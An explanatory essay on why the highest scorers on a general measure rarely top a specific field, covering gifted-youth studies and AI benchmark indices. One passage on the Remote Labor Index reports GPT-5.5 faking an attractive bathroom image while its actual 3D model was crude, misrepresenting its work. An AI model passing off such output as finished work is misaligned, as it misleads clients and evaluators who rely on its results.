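Extreme height may make the tallest basketball players less agile, which could explain why they aren't the best. Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, thinks such trade-offs are probably common, but shows that even without them, the people who rank highest in a trait tend not to be the best performers.

Suppose that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that the two are unrelated. Of ten people who are four standard deviations above average (+4) in intelligence, most will be roughly average in conscientiousness, and probably none will be as high as +2. A population with ten such people has around 500 at +3 in intelligence, and about 11 of those will be above +2 in conscientiousness.

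If we add the two scores, the ten most intelligent people average 4 and the 500 average 3. But the most conscientious of the ten is likely to be at about +1.5, for a total of 5.5, while the most conscientious of the 500 is likely to be at about +3, for a total of 6. The richest person therefore probably comes from the group of 500, even though its members are poorer on average.

The larger the population, the less likely it is that the person with the highest general score is also the best in a particular field. Among ten people, a correlation of 0.78 between the two gives an even chance that the same person ranks first in both. Among a hundred people, an even chance requires a correlation of 0.91. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* cites a proof from 1960 that, for any correlation below 1, the chance keeps falling as the population grows, towards what it would be if the two were unrelated.

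The person with the highest general score is still the best bet if we know nothing else. Lewis makes the same point about basketball, where he would bet on someone who is 6'11" over someone who is 6'4".

### The expected IQ of an outstanding performer

The formula for forecasting performance from a general score also works in reverse, so multiplying someone's performance by the correlation gives their expected general score. About one person in 31,600 performs at +4 or better in a given field. The last column of this table shows how many of 31,600 people have a higher IQ than the one expected for someone at +4.

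| Correlation | Expected IQ of a performer at +4 | 95% range | People out of 31,600 with a higher IQ than expected for the performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 114 | 86 to 143 | 5,300 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 105 to 155 | 720 |
| 0.8 | 148 | 130 to 166 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 157 | 148 to 166 | 2 |

The correlation of 0.24 between fluid reasoning and chess skill comes from Burgoyne and colleagues. The expected IQ of 114 for an outstanding chess player is based on the assumption that the average player has an IQ of 100, so it is too low if chess attracts people of above-average intelligence.

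If IQ correlates at 0.5 with performance in a field, someone with an IQ of 160 has only about a 1% chance of performing at least four standard deviations above the mean in that field, though this is still about 330 times a random person's chance. A general score can therefore be very informative about who might become outstanding, but it will almost never identify the best performer.

These numbers also partly support the claim that top performers owe their success to something other than general ability. At a correlation of 0.5, a performer at +4 has an expected general score of +2, which contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 to their performance, and other factors contribute the remaining 3. The share of a top performer's lead that comes from general ability is the square of the correlation, which is 25% here.

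But everything else includes practice, personality and luck as well as specific abilities. Numerical ability, the best predictor that Burgoyne and colleagues found, accounts for only 12% of the differences in chess skill. The post includes no test result to support its guess that some narrow part of Carlsen's intelligence would be extraordinarily high. One commenter on the post points instead to his memory, composure and physical fitness.

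The comparison with Messi is also an unfair test of IQ, because Barcelona had evidence of how he played football, which is much more specific than a general athletic score. A closer equivalent in mathematics would be results in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Another commenter estimates that about half the winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had won an Olympiad gold medal. If so, an Olympiad gold is an impressive predictor, but the Olympiad awards about 50 golds a year and there is about one Fields Medal a year, so a gold medallist's chance of winning a Fields Medal is still only about 1%.

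### When these figures would be wrong

The table assumes a joint normal distribution, in which general scores and performance each follow a bell curve and the relationship between them is a straight line with the same amount of scatter at every level.

Income and patent counts don't follow a bell curve. Most people have few or no patents, for example, while a few have dozens. Researchers can convert such results into ranks and fit the ranks to a bell curve, but this doesn't guarantee that the results have a straight-line relationship with general ability. The lower ends of the table's ranges are too low if a field requires a minimum level of general ability, and the expected IQs are too high if extra general ability stops helping above some level.

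The highest scorer on a predictor can also be likely to come first in the outcome if the predictor takes extreme enough values. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* simulated a predictor with far more extreme values than a bell curve would typically produce. The highest value was so far ahead of the rest that other influences rarely changed who came first.

### How much a correlation explains

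Gwern made a more serious mistake when he argued that a variable with a 0.25 correlation with success accounts for most of the variation in success, so no other variable could matter more. He had taken the square root of 0.25, which is 0.5, when he should have squared it. The correct share is about 6%, and explaining a majority requires a correlation above 0.71. A second variable, uncorrelated with the first, could still correlate with success at up to 0.97.

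*Why the tails come apart* makes a similar mistake by giving R² as 0.5 in an example where +4 on a predictor becomes an expected +2 on the outcome. That example needs a correlation of 0.5, so R² should be 0.25, meaning that the predictor explains a quarter of the variance.

### Comparing only very able people

Gwern had a better reason to think people underrate general ability. Graduate students and professional scientists have already passed through several rounds of selection, so range restriction weakens the correlation between their IQs and their success.

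Suppose that this equation describes the whole population:

performance = 0.5 × general score + everything else

General scores have a variance of 1, so their contribution to performance has a variance of 0.5² = 0.25. Everything else has a variance of 0.75, so the correlation between general score and performance is √0.25 = 0.5. Among people in the top 1% on the general score, the standard deviation of scores is only 0.31, less than five IQ points, so the contribution of general ability has a variance of 0.25 × 0.31² = 0.024. Everything else still has a variance of 0.75. Within this group, general ability therefore accounts for 0.024/0.774, or 3%, of the differences in performance, and the correlation falls to 0.18.

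| People included | Standard deviation of general scores | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.18 |

An extra standard deviation of general ability still raises the forecast by 0.5, but few people in the top 1% differ by that much.

Selecting people by achievement can also create a negative correlation between the qualities that contribute to it, which statisticians call Berkson's paradox. If a university admits only applicants with the same total of mathematical and verbal scores, any student who is better at mathematics than another must be worse verbally, so the two scores have a perfect negative correlation among its students. Similarly, if two grandmasters are equally good and one has a lower general score, that player must have more of something else that contributes to chess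 skill, such as practice. Someone who studied only grandmasters might therefore wrongly conclude that intelligence makes people practise less.

### Differences within the top 1%

Range restriction makes it hard to tell whether general ability stops mattering above some threshold, because we would expect a weak correlation among very able people either way. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, blame the popular belief in such a threshold on badly designed studies. A study of the question needs tests hard enough to distinguish among people in the top 1%, a large sample, several rare achievements to look for, and enough years for people to reach them.

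More than 2,300 members of the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, all in the top 1%, were divided into four equal groups by the sum of their mathematical and verbal SAT scores at about 13. More than 25 years later, the highest-scoring quarter were much more likely than the lowest-scoring quarter to have rare achievements such as doctorates, patents, scientific or literary publications, and incomes in the top 5%. According to Lubinski and Benbow, similar differences remain among people with the same level of degree from universities of similar standing, so access to better universities probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

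Within the top 1% of scorers, the highest quarter can be much more likely to excel in a field than the lowest quarter, even if scores and performance are only weakly correlated. If the correlation is 0.5 in the whole population, it is only 0.18 within the top 1%. Yet about 19% of the highest quarter should reach a level of performance that only 1% of the population reaches, compared with about 9% of the lowest quarter.

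In earlier work on the same project, *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls for 20 years and similarly found that differences in ability at 13 helped predict later accomplishments. The participants mostly came through talent searches, which attract ambitious families, but *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that researchers have replicated the findings in random samples of gifted people.

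Lubinski and Benbow also describe two groups whose mathematical or verbal scores put them in the top 1 in 10,000 before they were 13. The first had 259 people from a programme at Duke University, and the second had 320 from the precocious-youth study. About three decades later, 37% of the Duke group and 44% of the precocious-youth group had doctorates, compared with under 2% of the general population. Patents were held by 9% and 15% of the groups respectively, compared with about 1% of the general population.

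We can use these percentages to estimate the correlations in the whole population. If everyone in the two groups had a general score of +4, which is close to their estimated IQs, the joint normal distribution gives a correlation of about 0.45 for getting a doctorate and 0.3 for getting a patent. These rough estimates may be too high because gifted children are also likely to have educated parents. They suggest that general ability matters a good deal for both achievements but accounts for well under half of the variation in either.

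The advantage of the top 1 in 10,000 over the rest of the top 1% is less clear for academic careers. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (2015), a blog post by a former participant, quotes results for two cohorts from the top 1%, of whom 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. Among those in the top 1 in 10,000, the rate was 4.3% in the Duke group and 7.5% in the other group, but they were about a decade younger and had had less time to get tenure.

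A test score at 12 can also identify future scientists about as well as admission to a leading graduate programme does. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared 380 people who scored in the top 0.01% before they were 13 with 586 graduate students at top-ranked American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-thirties, the two groups were about equally successful. In *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) argue that interests and lifestyle preferences, as well as ability, affect how gifted people's careers turn out.

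All this is strong evidence against a threshold at the top 1%, at least for achievements of this kind. It is weaker evidence about the very best people in the world, because thousands of people get patents every year and there is only one world chess champion. *Intelligent People Tend To Be More Skilled in Chess*, an interview with the chess meta-analysis researchers, leaves it to future studies to find out whether intelligence still matters at the highest levels of the game.

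### Whether the general factor weakens at high ability

General ability could keep helping at the top while becoming a weaker predictor of a person's separate abilities. Spearman's law of diminishing returns is that scores on different mental tests correlate less strongly among more able people. A commenter on the decathlon post cited the law to argue that specific abilities matter more at the top, but gave no data. A 2017 meta-analysis by Blum and Holling found that the correlations between tests, and the tests' loadings on the general factor, fall as ability rises.

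Range restriction can make the law appear to hold when it doesn't, because it makes correlations lower in the top 1% than in the whole population. Comparing the top half with the bottom half is fairer, because range restriction lowers the correlations equally in both halves of a joint normal distribution. Tests that are too easy can also mislead, since able people all get nearly full marks and their scores no longer show who is better at what.

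If the law is right, very able people have more uneven profiles than people of ordinary ability. Suppose verbal and spatial scores correlate at 0.5 among people of ordinary ability and 0.3 among the very able. The two scores would then be at least two standard deviations apart for about 5% of people of ordinary ability and about 9% of the very able.

However, an uneven profile is not always evidence for the law. Some children in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematics had verbal scores near the cut-off for the top 1%. If the two abilities correlate at 0.6 at every level of ability, a child 3.7 standard deviations above the mean in mathematics has an expected verbal score 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, close to that cut-off.

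### Stories about famous physicists

Popular articles use anecdotes about physicists to argue both for and against IQ. One article, criticised by ragintumbleweed, gives Einstein an IQ of 205 to 225 without evidence. An IQ of 205 is seven standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, about one person in 780 billion would score that high, and 780 billion is several times the number of people who have ever lived.

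Richard Feynman is often cited on the other side because he supposedly scored only in the 120s on a school IQ test. Gwern calls such examples bogus, and nobody in the discussion produced a record of the test. But even if the story were true, the score would not be very surprising. About one person in 3.5 million is five standard deviations above average in physics ability. If physics ability and IQ correlate at 0.5, about one in six of those people has an IQ of 125 or less.

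The psychologist Lewis Terman tested William Shockley and Luis Alvarez as children for his long-running study of gifted Californians but did not select them for it. Both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. A commenter on the decathlon post quotes this account from a paper on spatial ability, which cites a 1992 book by Shurkin. The paper attributes their exclusion to Terman's reliance on a test of general ability, while Gwern attributes it to the small number of children Terman could follow.

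Two missed laureates are too few to show which explanation is right, and even a useful test would miss many people like them. If general ability correlates at 0.5 with performance in physics, a study that accepts only the top 1% in general ability will miss about 65% of future physicists who perform four standard deviations above the mean in physics. It will still find about 35 times as many of them as a random sample of the same size.

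## Where AI models depart from their overall score

An AI model departs from its overall score when its score on a benchmark differs from what the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) predicts. Ho and colleagues found such differences, called residuals, on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench. A low score on a hard benchmark is not in itself a departure, because the equation predicts low scores for every model if the benchmark is difficult enough. Departures matter most to someone choosing between AI models when they reverse the index's ranking.

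### Reversals among the leading models

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's ECI was two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1's. Yet in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports scores of 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. This benchmark has about 2,500 expert-level questions from many academic subjects, so luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 7.8 percentage points.

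We can roughly convert the reversal into index points. Epoch AI estimates that 5 ECI points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, which makes one unit of capability in Ho and colleagues' equation worth about 27 ECI points. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, Astra's two-point ECI advantage should give it a lead of about 5 percentage points. Fable 5.1 leads instead, by as much as the equation would predict if it were three ECI points ahead. For this pair and this benchmark, the index is therefore wrong by about five points, or four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

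An error of this size is normal. Predictions for one AI model typically miss by about 10 percentage points, so predictions of the gap between two models typically miss by about 14. This one missed by 13. The error reversed the order of the two models only because they were so close on the index.

Even smaller differences separate the leaders on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 long professional tasks:

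| AI model | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 56 | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 53 | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Epoch thinks Astra is probably more capable than Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 passed one more task. A difference of one task is no evidence of a real difference in ability, and Astra is ahead on the benchmark's separate score. Even Gemini 4 Carbon's lead of four tasks over Astra could easily be chance. Each of the four models also worked with different software, so the table compares combinations of model and software.

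A larger study shows less specialisation than it seems to. In *ReLE*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 304 AI models on Chinese-language tasks and ranked them under several sets of weights, such as one emphasising professional knowledge and another emphasising reasoning. They report that a model's rank shifted by up to 11.4 places depending on the weights, compared with about 5 on older benchmarks, and conclude that modern models are highly specialised rather than generally superior.

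That conclusion is too strong, because even if all 304 models moved 11 places between two rankings, the rankings would still have a correlation of 0.99. The shifts matter more near the top, where buyers are likely to look. Fang and colleagues mention a model that would rank 8th in a balanced ranking but only 32nd in professional work.

### Puzzles that people find easy

A single scale fails most clearly when people and AI models take the same tests. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI, which ask them to infer a rule from a few coloured grids, but near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models do well on GPQA and badly on the puzzles.

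On a single scale, no choice of difficulty or slope can have the person do better than the AI model on the puzzles but worse on the science questions. To fit the puzzle result, the equation must give the person a higher capability than the model, so it predicts that the person will also do better on the science questions.

A version of the ECI with four scales avoids this problem. Its developers fitted it in August 2026 to the scores of AI models and nine groups of people, ranging from average people to committees of experts. Each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has a weight for every ability:

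expected score = chance level + (1 − chance level) × σ(weighted sum of abilities − difficulty)

Suppose a person has a puzzle ability of +1 and a science ability of −1, while an AI model has the reverse. On a puzzle benchmark with a weight of 2 on puzzle ability, no weight on other abilities, a difficulty of 0 and no possibility of guessing, the person would score 88% and the AI model 12%. On a science benchmark with a weight of 2 on science ability and four answers to choose from, the person would score 34% and the AI model 91%.

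The developers named the four scales after the benchmarks that depended most purely on each one:

| Scale | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
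| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody tested them |

An AI model can place high on the science scale without being a better scientist than a committee of experts, because the benchmarks reward recall across a whole field, which is easier for an AI model than for a person. On a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, experts scored 43% and the best AI model scored 81%.

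The four-scale version predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. But most of that improvement may come from adding people, because the comparison included the puzzles that people find easy and AI models find hard. The improvement therefore doesn't show that we need four scales to compare AI models with one another.

The scores alone also don't determine the scales. The average test-taker had only about six scores, and 94% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had no score. Repeated fits of the statistical model produced different sets of scales. The developers got one consistent set only after assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of an AI model tend to improve on old ones.

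Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best AI models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence. The evidence that one scale can't rank people and AI models together is therefore much stronger than the evidence for where the best models stand on any of the four abilities.

### Uneven knowledge across languages

An AI model can be fluent in a language but know little about the places where people speak it. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,064 short questions about local history, customs and culture. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources in 11 languages, and 21 AI models answered each question five times.

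| AI model | All languages | French | Chinese | Thai | Portuguese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 79.7 | 56.8 | 71.0 | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 44.5 | 58.5 | 59.4 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.8 | 67.8 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 56.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.0 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 16.9 | 67.3 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.4 | 58.5 | 32.0 | 45.1 | 57.5 | 46.6 |
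| Doubao 2.0 Pro H | 44.3 | 48.0 | 55.7 | 30.9 | 56.1 | 34.0 |

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58 points higher in French than in Chinese. The questions differ between languages, and the Chinese ones may be harder, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 22 to 24 points higher in French. The remaining 35 points or so are specific to Opus 4.7, a departure several times as large as the reversal on Humanity's Last Exam.

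Opus 4.7 may know much more about China than its score suggests. Across all languages, it gave a non-committal answer 39% of the time, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6. When it did commit itself, it was right 64.5% of the time, more often than Opus 4.6. The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of two shares:

score = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of all questions that the AI model answers correctly, and b is the share it answers correctly among those it attempts. If Opus 4.7 was right on 60% of the Chinese questions it attempted, a score of 11.3 implies that it attempted only about one in ten. If the same was true of Thai and Russian, its other two very low scores, the three languages together would account for about two thirds of its non-answers. It would then have left 19% of questions unanswered in the remaining eight languages, close to the overall rate for Opus 4.6.

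So the low score could mostly reflect Opus 4.7 declining to answer. That doesn't help a user who wants an answer about Chinese customs, but concluding that the model lacks the knowledge could be badly wrong. Changing the instructions or training the model a little further might remove much of the gap.

The overall scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Pro H, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, are a point apart, but Doubao scores 24 points higher in Chinese and 13 points lower in Korean. Reluctance to answer does not explain these differences, since both models rarely declined.

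Chen and colleagues think these differences largely follow the amount of local material in the training data. In a small test of this idea, a model trained with an emphasis on French answered about 11 of 84 French questions correctly (13%), compared with about 3 (4%) for a general multilingual model of the same size. The two models also differed in other ways.

The benchmark has other weaknesses. Several of the researchers work at ByteDance, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first, also graded the answers. The researchers used GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao to check the questions' difficulty, and flagged questions for possible revision or replacement if these models often answered them correctly. This may have lowered the scores of related models. None of these problems seems likely to have caused the 35-point gap between French and Chinese for one version of Claude.

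### What coding reveals about mathematics

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a different way to compare fields. The researchers gave an AI judge two models' correct solutions to the same easy problem and asked which model was more capable. They repeated this for many problems and used the judge's choices to predict how well 16 recent models would do on harder problems. They calibrated the predictions using models from the previous half-year whose performance on hard problems they already knew.

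They then tried to predict performance in one field from solutions in another. The table shows the average squared error, so lower is better:

| Basis for the prediction | Error for coding | Error for mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Coding solutions | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Mathematics solutions | 2.52 | 0.42 |
| Average of the earlier models | 2.14 | 1.32 |

The range in the table covers predictions of both mathematics and science from coding or cybersecurity solutions. Coding solutions predicted mathematical capability about as well as mathematics solutions did. But mathematics solutions predicted coding capability with 18 times as much error as coding solutions did, which was no better than assuming every new model equals the average of earlier models.

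The correlation between AI models' coding and mathematics scores is the same in both directions, so the asymmetry in the study must come from what the judge can learn from the solutions. The study doesn't support the conclusion that a model that codes well must be good at mathematics, while one that is good at mathematics may be bad at coding.

Coding solutions show an AI model planning, using tools and recovering from mistakes, which may reveal a lot about its general capability. Mathematics solutions consist almost entirely of reasoning, and the judge couldn't reliably predict even mathematical capability from them. If coding solutions predict both coding and mathematics well, the two capabilities must be closely related among these models. The study therefore supports a general score more than it undermines one, though it covers only 16 models from a single year, and newer models tend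 to be better at both.

### Whole freelance projects

Time horizons differ more between fields than most benchmark scores do. In a 2025 comparison by METR, the best AI models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics and programming. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, although they were growing at a similar rate.

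Much paid work requires that. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI models can complete real freelance projects. The 240 projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept an AI model's work as at least as good as the professional's.

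The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results, here converted into numbers of projects:

| AI model or agent | Projects completed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 1.25% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.08% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 2.50% |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 7 | 2.92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
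| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

The AI models ranked much as we would expect from a general index, with the newer and generally stronger ones completing the most projects. Someone who knew only that leading models outscore experts on science questions would probably expect them to complete more than 16% of these projects, but would be underestimating how difficult the projects are.

Gemini 3 Pro is the obvious exception. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that it ranks behind much older systems. Epoch gave it an ECI of 154 when it came out in November 2025 and gave GPT-5.2 an ECI of 152 a month later, yet GPT-5.2 completed twice as many projects. This reversal rests on three projects out of 240, which is too few to rule out chance.

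The results are a more serious problem for time horizons, which are based on the assumption that tasks are harder for AI models when they take people longer. AI models were no less successful on the freelance projects that had taken professionals longer. They still fail at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A horizon of several hours in software therefore doesn't mean that an AI model can do most jobs of that length.

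A measure can also rank AI models well but exaggerate what they can do. For example, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models. Its ranking of the models correlated at 0.90 with the human one, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude, and an evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice.

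### The same AI model with different software

A harness is the software around an AI model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task. Changing the harness can alter a score more than changing the AI model.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested it with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

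Astra's two scores differ by 37 points, nearly five times Fable 5.1's lead over Astra on Humanity's Last Exam. ARC Prize uses the lower score, 62.7%, to compare Astra with other AI models. The higher score, 99.9%, may matter more to somebody who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's features, but it isn't comparable with a rival's score on the standard harness. An index that includes only one of the two scores will misjudge Astra either for comparison with other models or for use with OpenAI's features.

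The freelance results have the same problem. When the Center for AI Safety tested the three newest models, it gave them better software, which let them operate graphical programs and included a second AI agent that criticised their work before they submitted it. The budget was normally $50 per project, but $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. Some of the improvement over Opus 4.6, and perhaps some of Fable 5's lead, may therefore be due to the software and the budget.

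### Whether the gaps close within months

Defenders of a general index can reply that these gaps don't last. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score was about 0.5% in March 2026, and six months later Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness.

Steady progress in general capability could produce a jump as large as the one on the freelance projects, even without better software and even if the field were not catching up with the others. At 14 points a year, the best ECI score would rise by about 10 points in nine months. On a benchmark with a slope of 5, that is enough to raise a score from 2.5% to about 16%.

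The language scores allow a more direct comparison, because several versions of each AI model answered the same questions. GPT-5.2 scored 21 points lower in Japanese than in English, while GPT-5.5 scored only 11 points lower. However, the gap between French and Chinese grew from 24 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 58 in Claude Opus 4.7. A new version can be better in most languages but much less useful in one, and an overall score would not show this.

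METR's comparison also shows that AI models can improve rapidly in a weak field without catching up to their level in a stronger one. If horizons in every field double every four months, a field whose horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter will reach the stronger field's present level in about two years, but the stronger field's horizon will still be 40 to 100 times longer. An employer waiting for AI models to pass a fixed standard can count on that progress if the trend continues. But someone using a coding score to judge how well next year's models will operate a computer will need to correct for the same large gap as today.

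## Why scores on different tasks rise together

When a stronger AI model comes out, it usually beats its predecessor in nearly every field, and people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This pattern is called the positive manifold. If a real common cause produces it, we have reason to trust a general score as a guide to performance on an untested task. If the scores rise together because of which people or AI models took the tests, or which tests the researchers chose, performance on the new task may have little relation to those scores.

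### Spearman's common cause

Spearman likened the single ability behind his correlations to mental energy, and later researchers looked for its physical basis. Krakauer recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that Jensen suggested the speed or efficiency of the nervous system, and that others suggested a network linking the frontal and parietal regions of the brain.

If there is such an ability, a forecaster needs to know only how strongly performance on the new task depends on it. In the earlier battery of a verbal, a numerical and a spatial test, every pair correlates at 0.5 and each test has a loading of 0.71 on g. A new test on any subject with the same loading would correlate at 0.61 with the total of those three.

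### Thomson's overlapping samples

Thomson argued in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. In his theory, the mind has many small, unrelated abilities. Each test uses a sample of them, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

Six small abilities are enough to show how this works. Suppose people vary equally in all six, and a person's level of one gives no clue to their level of another. Each test score is the sum of the four abilities that the test uses:

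| Test | Small abilities it uses |
|---|---|
| Verbal | a, b, c, d |
| Numerical | c, d, e, f |
| Spatial | a, b, e, f |

Every pair of tests shares two abilities out of four, so every correlation is 2/4 = 0.5. The battery with a common cause has the same correlations. A psychologist who saw only the scores would find a general factor with a loading of 0.71 for each test, even though none of the six abilities contributes to all three tests.

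The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a new test, however. With a common cause and a loading of 0.71, the correlation with the total is 0.61. In Thomson's theory, it depends on which small abilities the new test uses:

| New test uses | Correlation with the total of the three tests |
|---|---|
| Four of the six old abilities | 0.82 |
| Two old and two new | 0.41 |
| One old and three new | 0.20 |
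| Four new | 0 |

Spearman's product rule can't settle the matter either, because Thomson's theory also predicts it. If the pool of small abilities is very large and each test samples from it at random, a test's loading on the general factor is the square root of the share of the pool that it uses. A test that uses 64% of the pool has a loading of 0.8, and one that uses 36% has a loading of 0.6. On average, two such tests correlate at 0.48, the product of their loadings. Gottfredson observed that complex tests have high loadings, and Thomson's theory explains this too, because complex tests use more of the pool.

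A general score could therefore predict performance on many new tasks even if Thomson was right, as long as those tasks draw widely on the same pool. It would fail for tasks that depend mainly on abilities outside that pool.

### Abilities that help one another

In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism. They suggested that a child's abilities may start out unrelated but help one another develop. For instance, a larger vocabulary helps a child follow an explanation of a puzzle, and better reasoning helps the child work out what an unfamiliar word means.

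Their equations follow this growth over time. A simple case with two abilities ends up here:

final vocabulary = potential for vocabulary + 0.25 × final reasoning

final reasoning = potential for reasoning + 0.25 × final vocabulary

A child's potential for vocabulary or reasoning is the level that ability would reach without help from the other. A child with a potential of 10 for both ends up at 13.3 on both. A child with a potential of 14 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning reaches 17.6 and 14.4. Both children have the same potential for reasoning, but the second reasons better because of a higher potential for vocabulary. If the two potentials vary equally among children and are unrelated, the final abilities correlate at 0.47.

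In this theory, g is a result of development. A general score should still predict performance on skills that developed alongside the tested ones, but there is less reason to trust it for a skill that neither helps the others develop nor benefits from them. The theory also implies that correlations between abilities should grow stronger during childhood, whereas a common ability present from birth could produce those correlations from the start.

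### Processes that many tests need

In Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory (2016), as in Thomson's, tests share processes, but some processes are shared much more widely than others. Nearly every test requires executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, while only some require verbal or spatial ones.

They also argue that strength in one kind of process can't make up for weakness in another. As a simplified version, suppose that a person solves a verbal problem only if both their executive and verbal processes succeed:

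chance of solving = chance that executive processes succeed × chance that verbal processes succeed

Someone whose executive processes succeed half the time can't solve more than half of problems, however good their verbal processes are. Raising their verbal success from 60% to 90% raises their score only from 30% to 45%. For someone whose executive processes succeed 95% of the time, the same improvement raises the score from 57% to about 86%. Differences in verbal ability therefore affect scores more among people with strong executive processes, which could explain why different tests correlate less strongly among very able people.

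Thomson's theory, mutualism and process overlap all reproduce the positive manifold without a single general ability, so a high average correlation is not evidence for Spearman's explanation over the others. The four explanations differ over what would happen if someone's abilities changed. Psychologists usually test each person only once, so ordinary test scores contain no information about that.

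### Differences between people and the workings of one mind

Denny Borsboom and colleagues have stressed that a factor describing how people differ need not describe how any one person thinks, as in the earlier comparison with chess.

Suppose some pupils are generally better than others at both French and mathematics, but each pupil revises only one subject an evening. If we test a hundred pupils once, those who do well in French will tend to do well in mathematics. If we test one pupil on a hundred mornings, that pupil will tend to do worse in mathematics on the days they do well in French. Both correlations are correct, but only the second describes what happens when a particular pupil spends more time on French.

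A general factor could also disappear without any change in how people think. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, scores would differ only by chance and would not correlate. The analysis would find no g, even if each person used a single ability for every task.

A correlation between coding and mathematics scores across many AI models means that developers whose models are good at coding also tend to produce models that are good at mathematics. It doesn't mean that training one of those models to code better would improve its mathematics.

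### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations for the correlations between AI benchmarks. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent and developers have to improve each one separately, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

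AI systems have shown both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo was better than any person at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word in fairly ordinary web text and then overtook specialised systems at a range of language tasks.

Scores in different fields can easily all correlate positively (a "positive manifold") just because of what developers choose to work on. Suppose that an AI model's score in each field is the sum of its developer's resources and a factor specific to that field, and that both vary equally. Scores in any two fields would correlate at 0.5, because rich developers can afford to work on everything. But scores in a field that no developer had worked on wouldn't depend on resources, so their correlation with scores in other fields would be zero. A general score would therefore be a good predictor of performance only in the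 fields that developers pay for.

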